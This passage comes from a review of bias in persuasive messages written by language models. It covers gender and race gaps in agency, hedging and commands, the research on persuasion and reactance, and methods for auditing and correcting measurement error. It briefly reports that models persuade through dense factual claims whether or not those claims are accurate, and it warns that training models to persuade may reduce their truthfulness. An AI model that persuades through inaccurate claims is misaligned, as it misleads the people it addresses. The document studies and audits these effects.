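| Reference letters | 4.64 | 9.33 | 10.84 | 9.44 |

Men's scores were higher throughout, which matches Pauli and colleagues' results for messages. Wan and Chang also conclude that models show more gender bias than human writers, but the table clearly supports this only for professor reviews. In biographies, two of the three models had a smaller gap than people did. The letters have no human comparison because Wan and Chang could not find a public collection of real ones. They used the 2023 letters that a model had written from a full paragraph of information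 instead.

In the comparison of letters, the gap was about half as large when the prompt described the person in detail. If the extra detail caused this, models rely on stereotypes more when the prompt contains less information about the person. That would be a problem for targeted messages, where the prompt may contain only one word about the reader. But the detailed letters came from an earlier study, so other differences could explain the smaller gap. A direct test would give one model both kinds of prompt.

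Scores also differed by race. In reviews by GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, Black professors had the lowest scores of the four racial groups, and Black women the lowest of all. In reference letters, White people had the highest scores and Black people the lowest. Neither Islam nor Pauli and colleagues varied the reader's race, so we can't tell from their results whether Black women receive different messages from White women.

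The gap also reverses in some occupations, which the overall averages don't show. In the human-written biographies, it was 32 points in favour of men for pastors but 17 points in favour of women for painters. Each figure comes from 120 biographies per gender. An audit of targeted messages could miss similar reversals between topics if it reported only one average.

### Do fairness instructions help?

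Wan and Chang also added an instruction to each prompt to "display no biases in language agency across gender or race". They measured bias as the variance of the groups' average scores. With two groups, this is half the square of the gap between their averages, so halving the gap from 10 points to 5 cuts the bias score from 50 to 12.5. The table shows the overall bias score with and without the instruction. This score averages the results for gender, race and the two combined.

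| Type of text | GPT-3.5 | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 50.7 → 29.9 | 50.6 → 24.9 | 37.1 → 58.9 |
| Professor reviews | 24.6 → 37.6 | 49.4 → 79.4 | 92.9 → 14.1 |
| Reference letters | 27.9 → 39.1 | 37.5 → 66.9 | 40.4 → 29.1 |

The instruction made bias worse in five of the nine cases. On average across the three types of text, it reduced bias in Llama 3, increased it in Mistral and barely changed it in GPT-3.5.

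Reducing one bias sometimes increased another. In GPT-3.5's reference letters, the gender score fell from 43.6 to 3.2, but the race score rose from 8.0 to 51.4. In its reviews of White professors, a 6-point gap in favour of men became a 17-point gap in favour of women. Mistral's reviews of Asian professors already favoured men by 8 points, and the instruction increased the gap to 23.

Wan and Chang suggest that the models may not understand what fairness in "language agency" means, since the instruction doesn't explain this technical term. A more basic difficulty is that a gap is a property of many texts, but a model writes each text separately. When it reviews one professor, it has no access to its other reviews, so it can't determine whether this one should be more or less agentic.

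Newer models may follow such an instruction better, and a plainer one, such as "Give the same reasons you would give a man", might work for targeted messages. But a fair-sounding instruction is no evidence of a fair result, so a developer would have to repeat the audit with the instruction in place.

### Adverts and political text

In *Towards Equitable AI*, Yilmaz and Ashqar (2025) found another kind of difference in financial advertising. They had ChatGPT write 1,700 slogans for 17 groups defined by gender, age, income, education or marital status. They sorted the slogans' key terms into four themes, including empowerment and financial matters, and compared each group's slogans with general ones. Slogans for women, younger people, and people with less money or education differed more from the general ones than slogans for older, richer or highly educated people did.

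ChatGPT's general slogans were closer to what it wrote for older, wealthy and educated customers. This resembles Kantharuban and colleagues' finding that chatbots' default recommendations suited White users best. But a slogan's distinctiveness doesn't show whether it is gentle or forceful. A slogan about empowerment could be either, so the study neither confirms nor contradicts the pattern in agency and hedging.

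Korver, Mostagir and Reda (2026), in *A Multi-Dimensional Audit of Politically Aligned Large Language Models*, tested nine models that had been given a political ideology. In one test, a model continued a description of a person, such as a 26-year-old marketing associate in Miami, who was "liberal" in one version and "conservative" in the other. Larger models tended to use angrier and more toxic language about people with opposing views. Measuring toxicity could detect this bias because the models were writing about opponents, whereas a campaign message is meant to persuade its reader.

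Real campaigns also tailor their messages by gender. In *Post-hoc Study of Climate Microtargeting on Social Media Ads with LLMs*, Islam and Goldwasser (2025) found that climate adverts aimed at women on Meta's platforms relied on caregiving and social advocacy, while those aimed at young adults relied on activism and concern for the environment. Models that write about family to women may be copying what advertisers already do.

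However, the evidence for this is indirect. Islam and Goldwasser asked language models to guess each advert's audience and explain the guess, then took the themes from those explanations. A model that associates women with caregiving might mention caregiving even when the advert hardly does. To find out whether models exaggerate the differences between real adverts or only repeat them, researchers could score the adverts and the model-written messages with the same method, without telling the judge the intended audience of either.

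## Does agentic, certain or commanding language persuade people more?

The PBI rises with agency, certainty and the number of commands. Anyone who treats a high score as a sign of persuasiveness assumes that each of these makes a message more effective. Experiments partly support this for certainty. Forceful demands seem to put readers off slightly on average, and there is little direct evidence about agency. The results also vary with the reader, the sender and the request.

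### Do hedges weaken a message?

In early research on hedges, the anthropologist William O'Barr studied over 150 hours of courtroom testimony and found that ordinary witnesses used more hedges, hesitations and filler words than judges and expert witnesses did. Researchers call this style powerless language.

Holtgraves and Lasky (1999), in *Linguistic power and persuasion*, had people listen to a persuasive message either with or without frequent hedges, hesitations and tag questions (such as "isn't it?"), which are features of "powerless" language. People who heard the powerless version thought less of the speaker and the arguments, and agreed less with the message. Areni and Sparks, in *Language power and persuasion*, found that the style affected attitudes to a new electronics product in print as well as on video, so the effect isn't only a reaction to a hesitant voice.

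These experiments varied several features at once, so they can't isolate the effect of hedges. Studies of hedges alone have had mixed results. Blankenship and Holtgraves (2005) found that a message with six hedges was less persuasive than one with none, but *Hedges, Tag Questions, Message Processing, and Persuasion* (Hosman and Siltanen, 2011) found that hedges had no effect. Tan and colleagues (2016) found more hedges in successful arguments than in unsuccessful ones on ChangeMyView, an online forum where people invite others to change their minds. This correlation doesn't show that hedges persuade, because careful writers may both hedge more and argue better.

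Oba and Berger, in *How Hedges Impact Persuasion*, offer an explanation for the conflict. They argue that hedges differ in how likely they make a claim sound, and in whether the speaker personally stands behind it. In two experiments with 111 people each, participants chose which of two articles to read. One would take longer for the same pay, but came with a recommendation from an earlier participant. Only the wording of the recommendation varied:

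| Experiment | Recommendation | Chose the longer article |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | "This will be a great article" | 63% |
| | "I believe this will be a great article" | 63% |
| | "I guess this will be a great article" | 20% |
| Personal view | "This will be a great article" | 68% |
| | "Looks to me like this will be a great article" | 63% |
| | "Looks like this will be a great article" | 44% |

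Only about 37 people read each version, so the difference between "looks to me like" and "looks like" could be due to chance, but the drop for "I guess" is much too large for chance to explain.

In a further experiment, 400 people imagined shopping for a product such as a blender. Hedges that suggested a high likelihood ("I'd argue") scored 4.91 for persuasion on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.25 for hedges that suggested a low one ("it feels like"), a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. Participants also rated speakers who used the high-likelihood hedges as more confident, and this difference in perceived confidence statistically accounted for the effect.

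Most of Islam's example hedges, such as "might" and "perhaps", suggest a low or middling likelihood and don't refer to the speaker. Hedges of these kinds were the least persuasive in Oba and Berger's experiments, so it probably makes sense that the PBI subtracts points for them.

Sounding confident also helps only if the speaker is credible. When 527 people read an opinion about a used car, "almost certainly" was more persuasive than "it feels like" if the opinion came from a mechanic they trusted (4.88 against 4.53). If it came from someone who knew little about cars, the two phrases were about equally persuasive (3.64 and 3.68). Islam's prompts did not name a sender, so we can't tell which case is closer to the climate messages.

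The gender gap in certainty is also small compared with the wording differences in these experiments. Messages to men scored 0.129 higher on average, or roughly one hedge fewer in every eight messages. Even if each hedge reduced persuasion by 0.6 standard deviations, messages to men would average only about 0.08 standard deviations more persuasive. The difference would be even smaller if many of the phrases counted as hedges are uses of "we can".

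### Do commands put readers off?

Psychological reactance is a reaction to a perceived threat to one's freedom. According to Brehm's 1966 theory, people who feel that a message is taking away a choice want that choice back. They may ignore the message, criticise its source or do the opposite of what they were asked to do.

Researchers long doubted that they could measure reactance directly. In 2005, Dillard and Shen compared four ways of measuring it, and the best one treated anger and negative thoughts as parts of a single reaction (Freudenreich and Penz, 2024, *Psychological reactance in assertive green advertising*). Researchers now commonly ask readers how irritated they feel and have them write down their thoughts, then count the critical ones.

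*Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) combined 33 studies from 2005 to 2024. Forceful language correlated with reactance at 0.20, equivalent to a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations between readers of forceful and mild versions of a message. Forceful language also correlated with anger at 0.21, and anger correlated with persuasion at −0.23.

Multiplying the last two figures gives a rough estimate of how much persuasion forceful language costs by making people angry:

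0.21 × (−0.23) ≈ −0.05

This is about 0.1 standard deviations. The true reduction in persuasion could be smaller, because people who already disagree with a message may be angrier and harder to persuade. Forceful language could also have benefits that partly offset the anger, such as conveying urgency.

Health messages show a similar pattern. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined 35 sets of results from 10,658 people. According to *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026), it found that forceful language made people feel their freedom was under threat, and that the resulting reactance was consistently but fairly weakly associated with less persuasion. The number of threatening features in a message did not predict how strongly people reacted, which raises doubts about the PBI's rule of adding the same 0.1 for every command.

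Some forceful messages cause little annoyance. *Investigating the Effects of Threatening Language, Message Framing, and Reactance* tested messages about organ donation on 1,350 people. Judging by the averages it reports, forceful wording increased the perceived threat to freedom by about 0.13 standard deviations and reduced the message's credibility by about 0.14. Anger and counter-arguing barely changed.

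### "You must" is not an imperative

Much of this research is less relevant to the imperative count than it seems. Reactance researchers often create a forceful message by adding "must" or "have to", which are not imperatives in the grammatical sense. Three experiments on environmental messages illustrate the difference. The table scores the quoted wording with Islam's certainty formula and counts the imperatives by hand:

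| Topic | Version | Wording | Certainty score | Imperatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving water | Forceful | "You must save water!" | 1 | 0 |
| | Mild | "It is worthwhile to save water" | 0 | 0 |
| Train travel | Forceful | "You must start now! Travel green and clean!" | 1 | 1 |
| | Mild | "It's worth starting now! Travel green and clean" | 0 | 1 |
| Saving energy or water | Forceful | "You must take the following steps" | 1 | 0 |
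| | Mild | "Choose the options that best fit your lifestyle" | 0 | 1 |

The forceful versions differ from the mild ones by using "must", which Islam counts as a sign of certainty. They contain no more imperatives than the mild ones, and fewer in the last experiment. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about plain commands such as "Call an installer today", but they suggest that one of the PBI's certainty words can make a message less persuasive.

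Mild messages raise the opposite problem because the PBI subtracts points for "perhaps" and "possible", even though researchers, including Miller and colleagues in 2007, have used words such as "perhaps" and "possibly" to make a message less threatening.

The two lines of research are compatible because a hedge can apply to a claim or to a request. "Solar might cut your bills" makes the benefit sound doubtful, which gives the reader less reason to act. "Perhaps you could call an installer" makes the request more polite without casting doubt on the benefit. The PBI treats both kinds of hedge alike, although the first may weaken a message and the second may help it.

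### Assertive environmental messages

The water-saving experiment in *Still Waters Run Deep* (2018) is especially useful because it measured behaviour instead of opinions. Researchers randomly divided 1,500 households in the Israeli city of Petah Tikva into three equal groups. One group received the forceful message on two postcards and a water bill, another received the mild message in the same way, and a control group received nothing. The local utility supplied daily meter readings.

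Over the five weeks after the first postcard, households that received the mild message used 7.6% less water than the control group, and those that received the forceful one used 6.1% less. The paper concludes that the mild message worked better, but the researchers compared each message only with the control group, and the 1.5-point difference between them could be due to chance. The mild message's effect was statistically significant in more weeks (seven, against two for the forceful one), but this doesn't show that it worked better. The safer conclusion is that both messages reduced water use and that "must" gave no visible advantage.

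NAAEE's *Optional conservation recommendations are more effective than mandates*, a summary from an environmental education association, describes the experiment on saving energy or water, which surveyed 857 people about five conservation steps. Offering a choice worked better than insisting, as measured by what people said they intended to do. However, the forceful version told readers to take all five steps, while the mild one let them pick, so some readers may have objected to the amount of work rather than the tone.

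Other research found that assertive environmental messages can work well. In the best-known example, *Go Green! Should Environmental Messages be so Assertive?* (2012), Kronrod, Grinstein and Wathieu found that assertive messages were more effective when readers considered the issue important, and gentler messages were more effective when they did not. Boston College's *Effectiveness of assertive calls to action rises with audience perception* summarises the same pattern across several studies. People who already want to save energy may see a command as encouragement, whereas people who don't see the problem first need a reason to act.

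The reader's view of the issue would then matter more than the number of commands. Islam's prompts stated the position each message should promote but not what the reader already thought. A command to support wind power could therefore suit one 30-year-old woman and irritate another.

Well-known findings about climate messages do not always replicate, though. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues retested three highly cited strategies in five studies with 3,216 participants and found limited evidence that they persuaded people (*A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*).

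### Does agentic wording help?

The most relevant research on agency concerns job adverts. In 2011, Gaucher, Friesen and Kay showed people adverts that contained mostly masculine wording, including agentic words such as "competitive", or mostly feminine wording. Women found the masculine adverts less appealing, apparently because they expected to belong less in such jobs. Doubts about their own skills did not explain the effect.

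Agentic wording could easily have a different effect in a campaign message than in a job advert. A job advert describes an employer and its ideal candidate, while a line such as "You lead the switch to solar power" praises the reader and doesn't ask her to join a competitive workplace. If the effect were the same, more agentic wording would make campaign messages less persuasive to women, and the PBI's plus sign for agency would be wrong for those readers.

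In the experiment on saving energy or water, the mild version, "Choose the options that best fit your lifestyle", presented readers as making their own decisions, while "You must take the following steps" made them the subject of an active verb but left them nothing to decide. If the greater choice explains why the mild version worked better, readers respond to having control, which a list of energetic verbs doesn't measure. A message can then have high agency in the psychological sense because it is less commanding, while the PBI treats agency and commands as both adding to the same kind of force.

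None of the persuasion experiments described here tested agency alone. Such a test would change only who is in control and keep the argument, certainty and request the same.

### What makes model-written messages persuasive?

Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, ran three experiments with 4,829 participants on policies such as a carbon tax and a ban on assault weapons. Messages written by language models changed more minds than a neutral text did, and they were about as effective as messages by ordinary people.

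Participants also described the message's author. Model-written messages were more persuasive to participants who thought the author had used more facts, evidence and logical reasoning, and a dispassionate voice. This doesn't prove that facts or calm wording caused the persuasion, because people who have just changed their minds may credit the author with good reasoning. But the link between a dispassionate voice and persuasion is hard to reconcile with the idea that pushier wording works better.

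The largest experiments, reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27%. Both mattered more than personalising the messages. A 51% increase would turn a shift of 4 points into one of about 6.

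AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, a summary from an American think tank, reports that dense factual claims were an important reason the models were persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions* warns that training models to persuade could therefore make them less truthful.

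None of the PBI's three parts measures how much information a message contains. "Solar cut the average bill here by $300 last year" has a certainty score of 0 and no imperative, yet it gives the reader a specific reason to act. "You will love solar! Go for it!" has a certainty score of 1 and an imperative but contains almost no information.

Differences in content could therefore matter more than the differences the PBI detects. Pauli and colleagues found that models relied more on logic in arguments addressed to men and more on emotion in those addressed to women. If readers of both genders find facts more convincing, women get weaker arguments, even if both sets of messages have the same number of hedges and commands. An auditor could investigate this by counting the checkable claims in each message.

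### Does tailoring make messages more persuasive?

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of tailoring messages to individuals. It reports two experiments from May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and another on school education with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's view. Some participants read a generic message, and others read one tailored to their personal traits and beliefs. Two more groups had a conversation with the model, and control groups received no persuasive message.

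The persuasive messages and conversations shifted attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, except for one type of conversation about immigration, which had no clear effect. The tailored messages did not clearly outperform the generic ones.

GPT-4 mostly presented the same arguments in the tailored and generic messages, which helps to explain why changing the wording made little difference to readers. In an analysis of the texts, the full tailored messages formed a separate cluster from the generic ones, so GPT-4 had changed how it wrote. But when another model reduced each text to a one-sentence summary, the summaries overlapped heavily.

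The researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 to 2 points or more, so they could have missed a smaller benefit. A gain of 1 point would be between a quarter and two-fifths of the total effect, and a campaign that reached millions of people might consider it worthwhile.

Other studies of tailoring have had mixed results. Argyle and colleagues note that Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found little gain from messages tailored by a language model, and that other researchers found significant benefits. Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people hold short debates with GPT-4 or another person, and GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents when it had personal information about the participant. A debate gives the model several chances to use that information, whereas the climate messages were about 50 words long.

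Studies disagree on whether conversation is more persuasive than a single message. Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from six-turn conversations, but Hackenburg and colleagues found conversation significantly more persuasive. AEI describes experiments during the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland in which chatbots shifted participants by about 10 points. Findings from short messages may therefore underestimate how much a chatbot could influence someone over a longer exchange.

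If tailoring adds little persuasion, much of the difference in style between messages to men and women also adds little. There would then be less reason to worry that models manipulate one gender more effectively, and less reason for tailoring, since a campaign would gain little from stereotyped messages.

### Do readers respond differently?

Ma and colleagues found that both age and gender affected the results of studies on forceful health messages. Petrova reports a hint that reactance reduces persuasion more in men than in women. If this is right, forceful wording could reduce support for a message more among men. Pauli and colleagues found that models write more directly to men, which could make those messages less effective, even though critics might describe the directness as an advantage for male readers.

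Age may matter in a similar way. The review *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* reports that younger people show more reactance than older people in several studies. GPT-4o and Llama used more imperatives in messages to young adults than in messages to people over 65, so they may have given the most commands to the readers most likely to resist them. But if those commands sounded friendly, as the informal style suggests, young readers might not have minded.

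People of the same age and gender can also react differently because of their values. Freudenreich and Penz showed 400 people in the UK one of the two train adverts each. The "must" version felt more threatening to people who cared more about pleasure and less threatening to people who cared more about the environment. Neither relationship was significant for the mild version. The evidence is fairly weak, because they tested four kinds of values in two groups and the two significant p-values were 0.025 and 0.046. Still, the pattern fits the finding that assertive messages work better on people who consider the issue important.

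Political views affect how threatening a message feels, whatever its style. In two experiments with pro-environmental appeals, *When Visual Communication Backfires* (2025) found that American conservatives felt more threatened than liberals by all the messages. But a message that feels threatening does not necessarily backfire. *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives* (Rode, Dent and Ditto, 2022) combined 20 experiments on messages about the scientific consensus, with 19,200 participants in total, and found no evidence that these messages backfired among conservatives, even if some readers resented them.

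Argyle and colleagues divided participants by their initial views and found that some groups were easier to persuade than others. Within each group, however, generic and tailored messages usually performed about equally well.

The sender's identity can also change the effect of the same words. In *The Sound of Persuasion*, AI agents with male or female voices, given the same prompt, phoned 4,300 people and tried to change their political views. Neither voice was more persuasive overall, but female voices were less persuasive when they took positions that conflicted with gender stereotypes, an effect not found for male voices.

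If readers respond differently, no single set of weights can turn wording into persuasive force for everyone. Suppose each command makes a message 0.05 standard deviations more persuasive to readers who care about climate change, and 0.05 less persuasive to those who don't. These figures are invented, but they show what can happen when a model writes to both groups:

| Commands for readers who care | Commands for readers who don't | PBI gap | Effect on readers who care | Effect on readers who don't | Gap in effect |
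|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2 | +0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

Giving both groups the same number of commands removes the gap in the PBI but doubles the gap in persuasive effect. With equal numbers of each kind of reader, an experiment that reported only the overall average for the two-command message would show no effect from the commands.

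## How should an audit of persuasive language be built and validated?

Before comparing groups, an auditor should define the feature of interest, choose observable signs of it, score the texts and validate the scores. This order comes from measurement theory, which social scientists use to measure things they can't observe directly, such as social class. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applied the theory to computer systems that score people, and *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) extended it to generative AI.

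### From an idea to a score

Wallach and colleagues separate four levels of measurement. An audit of hedging could fill them in like this:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Broad idea | Some readers receive less confident messages than others |
| Explicit definition | A hedge is wording that makes a claim sound less likely to be true. Statements of ability ("we can") and polite requests don't count |
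| Scoring instrument | A word list, classifier, LLM judge or set of instructions for human raters |
| Scores | The share of claims in each message that contain a hedge |

According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers often go straight from a broad idea to an instrument without first writing down a definition. The definition is then recorded only in the code, which makes it hard for other people to object to it. The PBI's treatment of "can" is an example. A written definition would have let a linguist, or a woman who receives such messages, point out the problem before anyone scored a text.

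Writing the definition down also helps show whether a disagreement is about the tool or the definition. A tool that misses "might" needs fixing, but if readers think that polite requests should count as hedges, a more accurate tool wouldn't help because the definition itself needs changing.

### Designing the prompts

Each request needs a version for every target group and at least two more for comparison:

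| Version | Wording | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Women | "Ask my sister to consider solar panels" | Comparison with men |
| Men | "Ask my brother to consider solar panels" | Comparison with women |
| No trait | "Ask my sibling to consider solar panels" | Shows which group departs from the default |
| Irrelevant detail | "Ask my sibling, who was born in May" (or "June"), "to consider solar panels" | Shows how much any small change affects the text |

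Suppose 30% of claims addressed to women contain a hedge, compared with 20% of claims addressed to men. If the figure is 20% when the prompt gives no gender, the model is adding hedges for women, whereas if it is 30%, the model is removing them for men. However, the rate when no gender is given isn't necessarily neutral.

The irrelevant detail serves as a placebo control. If the May and June messages differ as much as the messages to brothers and sisters, the gender gap may have little to do with gender. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) describes this kind of control in an audit of hiring, lending and medical triage, where some sets of profiles differed only in a hobby or a matched neighbourhood.

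An audit should word each request in several ways. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) asked eight models about each of 200 stereotypes, using five equivalent questions. In 17.1% of cases, a model's choice changed between wordings. Some of this was chance, since asking an identical question three times gave inconsistent answers 6.3% of the time, compared with 10.5% for three different wordings. With the same number of responses, the average error in the bias score was 10.63 points using one template and 1.86 using a random mix of many.

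An audit needs several topics and models because a gap in messages about energy may reverse in messages about health, and a result from three models may not hold for language models in general. *PowerBench* (2026), a study of bias in how models respond to requests that shift power, treats its 24 models as a sample and allows each to respond differently.

The auditor should also keep the settings that ordinary users have, including the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. Lowering it makes the outputs more alike, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against doing this to reduce noise, because it changes the model's behaviour and can bias the result.

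Finally, all versions should ask for the same length, and the auditor should count the words the model writes. Pauli and colleagues checked that models with longer outputs did not have larger gender gaps, but an audit also needs to compare the lengths of each model's messages to men and women. If the lengths differ, the auditor shouldn't rely only on rates per 100 words, because a longer message with more commands may put more pressure on its reader.

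### Why are messages from one prompt not independent?

Ten messages from one prompt share a topic, a situation and often the same stock phrases. If a prompt about polar bears happens to produce gentle language for women, all ten messages to women may be gentle. These messages are good evidence of how the model responds to that prompt, but weak evidence of how it writes to women on other topics.

Treating such messages as independent makes a result look more precise than it is. Miller shows this with a reading test that has several questions about each passage. The standard error was 0.44 when every question counted separately and 1.34 after accounting for the shared passages.

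The simplest remedy is to average the message scores for each version of a prompt, subtract one average from the other, and treat the difference as a single observation. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses averages similarly, to avoid treating about 2 billion data points as independent evidence. Another option is to estimate uncertainty by resampling whole prompts, with all their messages, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with questions.

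Several messages per prompt are still useful, because they average out the randomness in the model's wording. For *n* prompts with *K* messages per version, Miller's approach leads to this formula for paired prompts:

variance of the estimated gap = (*V* + 2*W* / *K*) / *n*

*V* is how much the true gap varies from prompt to prompt, and *W* is how much messages vary when the prompt stays the same. Adding messages per prompt reduces only the second term, while adding prompts reduces both.

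The next table shows four ways to allocate 200 messages per group. It uses invented values (*V* = 0.2, *W* = 0.7), with scores scaled to a standard deviation of 1 across all prompts.

| Prompts | Messages per version | True standard error | Standard error if every message counts as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 200 | 0.45 | 0.08 |

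The naive calculation understates the uncertainty more than fivefold with a single prompt. With 200 prompts, it slightly overstates the uncertainty, because comparing two versions of the same prompt removes some of the variation between topics.

A reasonable design would have 150 requests across ten or more topics, with four versions of each request and four messages per version, for a total of 2,400 short texts per model. If the gap differs a lot between topics, the auditor should also resample whole topics, since requests on the same topic may be similar.

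### Testing the scores

A score should first be repeatable. Jacobs and Wallach describe a respected New York teacher whom a statistical model rated 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is unlikely to have changed that much, so the rating was probably unreliable. A word list always gives the same text the same score, but an LLM judge or a human rater may not, so the auditor should have them score some texts twice.

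Repeatability doesn't show that the score measures the right thing, which is the question of construct validity. The table gives six tests of it, using a measure of hedging as the example:

| Test | Passing result | Failing result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against human labels | The tool marks most real hedges and little else | It marks "together, we can" |
| Agreement with other measures of certainty | Readers find messages with high hedging scores less certain | Readers' ratings are unrelated to the scores |
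| Separation from other traits | Warm and cool messages with the same claims have similar scores | Warmer messages score as more hedged |
| Response to edited texts | Changing "will" to "might" raises the score, but changing "can" to "are able to" doesn't | The score changes with "can" even though the meaning stays the same |
| Equal accuracy across groups | Error rates are similar in messages to men and women | False alarms are more common in messages to women |
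| Prediction of readers' reactions | The score helps to predict how far readers believe new messages | It adds nothing to what topic and length already predict |

For the first test, at least two people should label a random sample of messages without knowing who each was written for. The sample must include messages in which the tool found nothing, because it may have missed something in them. The auditor can then report precision (the share of marked hedges that are real) and recall (the share of real hedges that the tool marks). The auditor should report both figures for every component of an index, because an accurate count of commands doesn't make up for an inaccurate count of hedges.

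Agreement between two measures is weak evidence that either is accurate if both make the same mistake. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Two tools that both use arrests as a stand-in for crimes will agree, even though people commit crimes without being arrested and police arrest innocent people. Similarly, two word lists that both include "can" would label the same messages as hedged, even if some of them are not. Comparing the lists with readers' ratings would be more informative.

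An audit score can correlate modestly with politeness and still measure something separate, since hedged messages may be a little more polite. Islam's comparison with VADER covered only sentiment. An auditor should also check how the total score and each component correlate with length, warmth and formality.

Edited texts are especially useful because the auditor knows how the scores should change. An auditor could take 50 messages and make one edit to each, such as replacing "Call an installer" with "It's time to call an installer". This edit should lower a count of imperatives but leave a good measure of directives unchanged. Swapping "brother" for "sister" in a finished message should not change any score.

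A null test checks whether the audit reports a gap where none exists. The auditor randomly splits multiple messages generated from the same prompts into two sets and compares the sets. If more than about 5% of the splits show a gap that is significant at the 5% level, the statistical method produces too many false alarms.

In the last test, readers, preferably from each target group, should rate the messages for pressure or confidence. Their ratings would show whether the score captures what people notice, though not whether the messages persuade them. The test should use messages that played no part in developing the measure, because a tool can fit the quirks of the texts it was developed on.

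These tests have no universal pass mark. Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is a matter of degree, and Wallach and colleagues argue for stricter standards when more depends on the result. A company could use a rough measure to find messages worth reading, but a regulator would need much better evidence before fining that company.

### How uneven errors create a false gap

Scoring errors that are more common in one group can make groups appear to differ when they don't. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of height on dating websites, where both men and women exaggerate but men do so more often and by more. Anyone who took the profiles at face value would overestimate the difference in height between men and women.

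The same thing could happen with hedges. Suppose a model writes 1,000 messages to men and 1,000 to women, and 300 in each group contain a real hedge. The tool marks 90% of the hedged messages in both groups. It also wrongly marks 5% of the unhedged messages to men and 20% of those to women, perhaps because "together, we can" is more common in messages to women.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Messages with a real hedge | 300 | 300 |
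| Hedged messages that the tool marks | 270 | 270 |
| Unhedged messages that the tool marks | 35 | 140 |
| **Total marked** | **305 (30.5%)** | **410 (41.0%)** |

The tool reports a gap of 10.5 percentage points although the true gap is zero. Its overall accuracy is 88%, which many researchers would consider good. With this many messages, the false gap would also be highly statistically significant, and collecting more messages would increase its significance.

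Errors like these occur in practice. In *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) compared Perspective API's toxicity labels with human labels on 448,000 online comments. The tool was 92% accurate, but more likely to wrongly label a comment toxic if the writer disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. In one analysis, its labels produced a small negative relationship between toxicity and the number of likes, while the human labels showed no detectable relationship. They also reviewed 48 studies that used trained text classifiers. Most reported some measure of accuracy, but only one corrected its results for the classifier's errors.

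### Correcting the gap with hand labels

People can label a random subset of the messages, and the auditor can use the errors they find to correct the totals. In the example, suppose they label 200 messages from each group. An average sample would give these results:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms among 200 messages | 7 | 28 |
| Missed hedges among 200 messages | 6 | 6 |
| Correction (misses minus false alarms) | −1 in 200, or −0.5 points | −22 in 200, or −11 points |
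| Tool's original figure | 30.5% | 41.0% |
| **Corrected figure** | **30.0%** | **30.0%** |

The false gap disappears. This is a simple case of design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed for social scientists who label texts with language models. Their method gives each text a corrected score:

corrected score = *g* + (*R* / *π*) × (*Y* − *g*)

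Here *g* is the predicted label, *Y* is the human label, *R* is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 otherwise, and *π* is the probability of choosing that text for labelling. In the example, *π* is 0.2 and *g* is the tool's label, with 1 for a hedge and 0 for none. A message without a human label keeps its original score. A false alarm in the labelled subset gets 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.2 = −4, because it represents itself and four similar mistakes elsewhere. A missed hedge gets 5. The averages of these scores are correct, even though the scores make no sense for single messages.

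In the full method, a machine-learning model predicts the human label from the tool's label and other information about the text. To avoid overfitting, the auditor trains this model on some of the labelled texts and applies it to others. The correction works even if the predictions are poor, as long as the auditor knows each text's probability of being selected for human labelling and none is zero. These probabilities can differ, so an auditor could label half of the messages containing "can" and a tenth of the rest to focus human effort where mistakes are likely.

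Correction makes the result less precise because it relies on a small labelled sample. In the example, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would be about ±4 points without correction, but centred on the wrong number. With correction, it would be about ±7 points, compared with ±9 for the hand labels alone, so using the tool still improves precision even though its raw gap was false.

Egami and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. On a misinformation task where the language model was 78% accurate, combining its labels with 100 human ones reduced the typical error to 4.3 points, from 5.0 with human labels alone. On a toxicity task where the model was 57% accurate, the error fell only from 5.0 to 4.9. Using the model's toxicity labels without correction gave an estimate about 35 points off.

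Another common correction uses the tool's error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to estimate them from human labels. Sensitivity is the share of hedged messages that the tool marks, and specificity is the share of unhedged messages that it leaves unmarked:

corrected share = (marked share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

An auditor must estimate these rates separately for each group. In the example, specificity is 0.95 for men and 0.80 for women, and correcting each group's result with its own specificity gives 30% for both. Using the pooled figure of 0.875 instead gives 23% for men and 37% for women, which widens the false gap from 10.5 points to 13.5.

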